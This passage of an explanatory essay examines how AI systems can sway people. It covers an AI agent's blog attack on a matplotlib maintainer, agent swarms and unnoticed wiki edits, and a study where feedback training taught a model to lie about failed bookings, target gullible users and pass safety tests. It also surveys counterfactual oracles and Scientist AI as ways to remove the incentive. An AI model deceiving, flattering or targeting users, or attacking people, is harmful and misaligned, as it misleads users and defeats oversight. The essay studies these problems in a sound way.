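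It is less clear how much a person directed the attack. Shambaugh thought it "more than likely" that nobody had told the agent to write the post, but he said this before he knew who ran it, which model it used or what its standing instructions were. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody had yet claimed responsibility and that the agent was still active. The operator later came forward, according to the title of one of Shambaugh's follow-up posts. They had a reason to play down their own role, so their word alone could not prove that the agent acted independently. The case does show that the software could publish a personal attack, whoever had the idea.

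Shambaugh calls the attack "ineffectual", though he thinks it would work against the right person. He worries that an employer might later ask a chatbot about him and be given the accusations as fact. The agent apologised, then kept submitting code to other projects.

Matplotlib could reject the agent's code, but it had no control over the agent's blog. A large AI company couldn't simply switch the agent off either, because OpenClaw agents run on many private computers with a mix of commercial and open models. If a developer cuts off access to its commercial model, the operator can switch to an open one. The websites and platforms where agents publish are therefore often better placed to limit their reach.

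### Groups of AI accounts

One agent with a blog has few readers, but many accounts that appear to agree could have more influence. Following earlier work, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, distinguishes swarms from simpler operations:

| Type of operation | How it works | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Automated botnet | Many accounts post automatically | People write or choose the messages |
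| Coordinated synthetic personas | Accounts with different identities spread aligned content | People direct most of what the accounts do |
| Malicious AI swarm | Several agents keep partly lasting identities, share information and adapt to reactions in pursuit of a common aim | People may set the aim, but the agents have some autonomy in pursuing it |

The definition comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They forecast that such swarms could imitate human social behaviour and manipulate beliefs across whole populations, but add that the impact "is not predetermined". They are warning about what existing techniques could make possible, and do not measure a swarm that changed an election.

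As with captions written for supporters, the danger is that readers mistake one source for many. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be false as true, and that each person is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. If ten people repeat it independently, the odds that it is true rise to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If one system runs all ten accounts, the reader has heard from only one source, and the odds should be 2 to 1.

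Researchers have documented parts of a swarm. In the Zurich test, AI accounts changed minds on Reddit, at least among people who had asked for counterarguments. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June 2026, and that nobody noticed until late August. The agents appear to have coordinated with one another.

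The large numbers, apparent coordination and weeks without detection resemble the forecast, but the edits were not a campaign to change public opinion. The edits that the Wikimedia Foundation found on its own sites were not on pages that general readers see. These cases make autonomous coordination more plausible but do not show that it persuades anyone.

Activity that appears to come from AI can also turn out to be human. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of activity by humans posing as AI. A researcher who counted every account there as an autonomous agent would overestimate what agents can do.

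Platforms can restrict swarms by limiting automated posting, checking that each account belongs to a real person, and looking for accounts that act together. These measures would make it harder to run thousands of fake personas, but they would do little about thousands of real supporters posting captions that a campaign's software wrote.

### What people still pass on

An AI system without accounts or web tools can't publish anything itself, and one without personal data can't tailor its messages to a person before that person starts talking to it. Both limits reduce the system's influence, but it can still reach the public through people who choose to share what it writes.

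For example, the technology site Ars Technica published, then withdrew, an article about the attack on Shambaugh that contained quotations AI had invented and attributed to him. The AI system did not need access to the site's publishing software, because the newsroom published the false quotations itself.

A rule that a person must approve everything an agent posts has the same weakness. The rule could stop a false murder tip or a personal attack if the person reads the text carefully. But most writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues accepted AI versions of their own opinions unchanged, and someone approving a hundred posts a day for an agent is unlikely to be more careful.

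## Removing the system's stake in the effects of its answers

Even with limits on output and access, people can act on the answers a system does give. A third strategy is to train the system so that it gains nothing from the effects those answers will have. A forecaster who earns the same fee whether a bank survives or fails has no reason to start a run on it, although a careless forecast could still start one.

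An AI system "gains" from an effect, in this sense, if the effect leads training to strengthen the behaviour that caused it.

### What training on user reactions teaches

Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on their users' ratings, which are free, arrive constantly and reflect what customers like. But a model can also get a good rating by telling people what they want to hear.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training on user feedback could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training. Other models played the users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics, and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama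 on these ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some users wanted to take drugs or steal and gave high ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme. It also learned to say that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error.

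In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible, using descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. Its reply could change even when only the description of the user's character changed. If answers were chosen for accuracy, there would be no reason to target users this way. A model has less scope to target paid raters, since it usually has no information about them.

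Standard tests missed most of the harmful behaviour. The model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored about the same on flattery and toxicity as the original Llama. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning the weather in New York.

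All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users are like them. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a milder case involving ratings from real users. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' long-term well-being, treats flattery as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation.

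Later evidence suggests that rewards are not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image. Before preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

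These models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the result doesn't contradict the experiment with repeated user feedback. But it means that removing the reward for approval would leave in place any flattery a model had learned by imitating people.

### Accuracy can also reward steering

A developer could reward a system for accurate predictions instead of popular answers. But if people read a prediction before the outcome is known, the prediction may change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer will default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

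The problem is much older than AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people's reactions could make them wrong. In 1954 economists showed that some forecasts remain correct after publication. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even without knowing in advance how people will react. It also showed that these forecasts can be undesirable.

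Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 0 per cent, nobody withdraws money and the bank survives. If it is 100 per cent, everyone withdraws and the bank fails. A forecast of 50 per cent causes some withdrawals, and the bank fails half the time. All three forecasts match what happens, but they do not earn the same score under a common measure of error:

error = (outcome − forecast)²

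If a bank's failure counts as 1 and its survival as 0, a forecast of 50 per cent always has an error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent have no error when they bring about the outcomes they predict. Training that minimises the error measured after publication therefore favours these extremes, and rewards a forecast that causes a bank run as much as one that prevents it.

Kehrenberg and colleagues would call the forecast of 50 per cent "stable", because no other forecast would fit the resulting events better, but not "optimal", because another forecast would cause events that are easier to predict. A developer who trains a system for optimality in this sense is training it to influence events so that they become easier to predict.

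*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, warns of an extreme version, in which a powerful system could make the world predictable by eliminating or controlling the people in it. That is speculation about future systems, but the incentive in the bank example requires only a forecast that people believe and a reward that depends on what they do next.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

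The counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by separating the answers that earn rewards from the answers that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the procedure:

1. The oracle predicts a quantity that someone can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that nobody will ever read the answer.
3. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
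4. If the draw does not hide it, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the actual outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score for accuracy. The score must be highest, on average, when the oracle gives the expected value of F. One suitable score is −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the answer 6 scores −4 either way, while the answer 8 scores −16 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of −8.

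The oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, regardless of the answer's effects. It therefore maximizes its reward by answering every question as though nobody would read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers react to the oracle's predictions:

actual profit = 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × prediction

The baseline is the profit a company would make if nobody saw a prediction. For a baseline of 6, the two kinds of training favour different answers:

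| What earns the reward | Best answer | Actual profit once people read it | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when nobody reads the answer | 6 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 | +1.8 |
| Accuracy after people read the answer | 10.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 | +4.5 |

The self-fulfilling answer is the solution to x = 4.2 + 0.6x. In the experiment, a small neural network trained only on hidden answers learned to predict the baseline almost perfectly. Its public predictions stayed wrong because publishing them raised each company's profit by 30 per cent. The counterfactual oracle still influences profits, but it doesn't choose its answers to influence them.

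The method produces little training data. If the draw hides 1 per cent of answers, only about 100 of every 10,000 questions can be used to train the oracle. The designers must also be able to measure the outcome without having read the answer. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they would have to try the treatment in the hidden cases too. Most requests to a chatbot, such as a request to explain a party's housing policy, have no later outcome to score.

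People may also ask again when an answer is hidden. If they read the second answer, it can affect the outcome, which the first answer was supposed to predict as if nobody had read an answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the design, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be hidden too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be predicting an extremely unlikely world full of frustrated users. If each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being hidden, three in a row would be hidden once in a million attempts.

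Using several oracles can undo the design even if each one works perfectly. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies asking separate oracles about computer chip prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but expects people to read the other's. If this happened in the profit example, and investors reacted the same way to either forecast, each oracle would answer 4.2 + 0.6 × the other's answer. Both conditions hold only when both answers are 10.5, so the self-fulfilling prediction returns.

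Another commenter objected that an oracle might keep giving a manipulative answer until somebody read the answer and helped the oracle. Armstrong replied that designers can define the reward so that it ends with each question. But a system trained this way may still take later effects into account. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training may well produce systems that ignore those effects, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

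### Scoring advice as if the client had accepted it

Someone asking for advice usually wants to know which action would work best, and a prediction of what will happen anyway doesn't answer that. An adviser trained to get good results has a reason to manipulate the client into following its advice, because advice achieves nothing if the client ignores it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes judging advice by the results it would have if the client accepted it.

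- Ordinary score = chance of acceptance × benefit if accepted
- Drexler's score = benefit if accepted

Suppose a treatment would give a patient 10 units of benefit. A plain description persuades 30 per cent of patients to accept it, while a frightening exaggeration persuades 80 per cent. Ordinary scoring uses the average benefit per patient, which is 3 for the plain description and 8 for the exaggeration, so training would favour the exaggeration. Under Drexler's rule both descriptions score 10, so exaggerating does not raise the system's score.

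Drexler's rule has a drawback when people are unlikely to follow the best advice. If 80 per cent of patients would accept a milder treatment worth 6 units, recommending it would produce 4.8 units on average, compared with 3 for recommending the stronger treatment. The rule still favours the stronger one. A developer could reduce this loss by having the system list both options with their benefits and burdens and leave the choice to the patient.

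The designers also need to calculate the benefit for people in general, not only for those who would accept the advice. Advice to run marathons might look excellent if only healthy people took it. The rule doesn't determine who defines "benefit". If a seller defines it as sales, the system will recommend whatever sells most when customers comply, although it still gains nothing by pressuring them to comply.

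### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a more general design called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for the central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given a fixed body of evidence.

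The design tries to avoid teaching the Predictor to imitate people by treating most text as evidence that someone said something. For example, a claim from the Flat Earth Society becomes "the society stated this in 2025", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A state newspaper's praise for a policy would likewise become evidence about what the newspaper printed. If this worked, it would help with the kind of flattery that Yang and colleagues found before preference training, which removing rewards for approval would not prevent.

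The Predictor's training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of releasing an answer are never used to reward the Predictor or to select between versions of it. This rules out learning from thumbs-up ratings and choosing between versions by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be. The Predictor may still estimate the effects of its own answers, such as how a share price would react to a forecast. Developers may add later events to the evidence for a new round of training, but only as ordinary observations.

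Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Roughly, if the starting assumptions treat two futures alike, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. Rewarding the system for bringing about one of them would break this symmetry. The definition gives no protection when the starting assumptions treat the futures differently, and they concede that outsiders would find it hard to tell from a system's answers whether it meets the definition.

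Separate software, called the scaffold, decides which answers to release. It includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. This design is meant to keep any goals in code that people can inspect.

The main safety result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit despite the guardrail:

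chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If possible Predictors are grouped by their distance from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number, so the theorem doesn't yet give a probability.

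The argument that R is tiny applies to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that seriously harms the mental health of 100 users, with the guardrail wrongly approving 100 important messages to each. If each mistake independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one mistaken belief, for instance that a certain kind of reassurance is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. Slanted political answers often share a cause in this way, so the example only weakly supports a small R for effects on public opinion.

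The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than proving it.

The argument also excludes several common sources of influence, such as people who misuse an honest Predictor and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It assumes that nobody has rigged the evidence, and it deals with only one Predictor at a time. Much of the design depends on labelling the evidence, but Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished method for doing this. Scientist AI is a serious proposal for removing one cause of manipulation, but it hasn't yet been shown to work in a deployed chatbot.

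### When several answers would come true

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a prediction of what happens "if unread" doesn't apply to anyone who reads it, because reading it makes its assumption false. For example, an investor might read that a company will earn 6, when it will earn 7.8 because the prediction was read.

Asking for an answer that stays true after people read it creates a different problem, because more than one answer may meet that requirement. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. Announcing a chance of 0.1 discourages everyone enough to make 0.1 correct. Announcing 0.9 brings in enough money and effort to make 0.9 correct. Announcing 0.8 would also make 0.8 correct, but announcing a slightly different number would push the real chance away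 from 0.8. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify reporting one of these numbers over the others, even though the choice affects the founder's future.

Scientist AI leaves such choices to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig proposes a rule that leaves nothing to choose at that point. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

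Here C′ is any part of the set, including the empty set, and f(C′) is what the chance of success would be if the oracle announced only that part. The set must contain exactly the chances that could result from people acting on all or part of the answer. Many sets may qualify, so the oracle reports the smallest, which Heitzig proves always exists.

One can build the answer by starting from the chance if the oracle said nothing, which is 0.4 in the startup example. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it further, and the sequence approaches 0.1. The smallest set therefore includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Heitzig also describes a wider version that treats all the self-fulfilling answers alike, which here gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

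For the company with a baseline profit of 6, a version of the rule that reports only ranges would give a range from 6, the profit without a prediction, to 10.5, the self-fulfilling profit. This holds as long as announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than announcing one of the numbers in it.

The rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but the designers still have to choose between the versions, and their choice matters to the founder. She might give up if she sees the smallest set, with nothing above 0.4, but she would learn very little from a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The oracle also needs estimates of how people would react to answers that nobody has given them, and Heitzig lists making those estimates as an open problem.

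### Reacting to a prediction nobody has shown you

People can change their behaviour merely because they believe an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told some of them that an AI had predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B.

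The boxes' contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Taking only Box B makes sense to someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. In the first experiment, 41 per cent of people who believed an AI had made a prediction took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent of those who believed a random draw had filled Box B. In the larger second experiment, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent, respectively.

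A human expert's prediction can influence people's choices at least as much as an AI's. In a third experiment with imagined situations, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 11 per cent of the time with no prediction, 27 per cent when an AI had supposedly predicted it, and 37 per cent when a human expert supposedly had.

These results don't show people conforming to a published forecast, because participants chose before seeing any prediction and no AI had actually made one. The fourth experiment came closer, since people played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, more of them did so over time. Naito and Shirado see this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who took Box B alone earned nothing, since it was empty in every round, and so had good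 reason to switch.

The experiments complicate the case for the counterfactual oracle, which assumes that an unread answer has no influence. People who know that a hidden prediction exists may act differently because of it, so a world where nobody reads the answer can still differ from a world without the oracle. But this effect doesn't depend on what the hidden answer is, so it gives the oracle no incentive to choose one answer over another.

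### Honest predictions and other people's aims

A system with no stake in the effects of its answers can still help someone who has one. A campaign could ask an honest predictor which of 100 leaflets would win the most votes, then print that leaflet. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model that picked a small chatbot's most persuasive replies only had to predict how people would react.

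Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build their Predictor into a system that pursues goals. A guardrail could block campaign messages if its operator counted them as a harm, but a campaign running its own copy would have no reason to count them as one. Removing the system's stake therefore protects the public from manipulation that training would otherwise encourage by accident, but offers much less protection from someone who wants to manipulate the public.

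Commercial competition can also restore the stake after training has removed it. A company that never trains on ratings might still keep whichever version attracts the most subscribers, and if flattery attracts subscribers, that will tend to be the more flattering version. Consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection, so a company that fully adopted it would have to give up a common way of improving products. It would also lose useful information, because a bad rating sometimes means that an answer was wrong. As a compromise, the company could use complaints to find doubtful answers, then have experts judge them without knowing whether the user was pleased.

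Auditors could test whether a system still has a stake in the effects of its answers by changing only how gullible the user is and checking whether the facts in the answer change too. The trained Llama model would have failed this test if auditors had chosen the right users. But Williams and colleagues found that general tests missed the behaviour, so auditors would need conversations like those used to train the system, which usually only the developer has.
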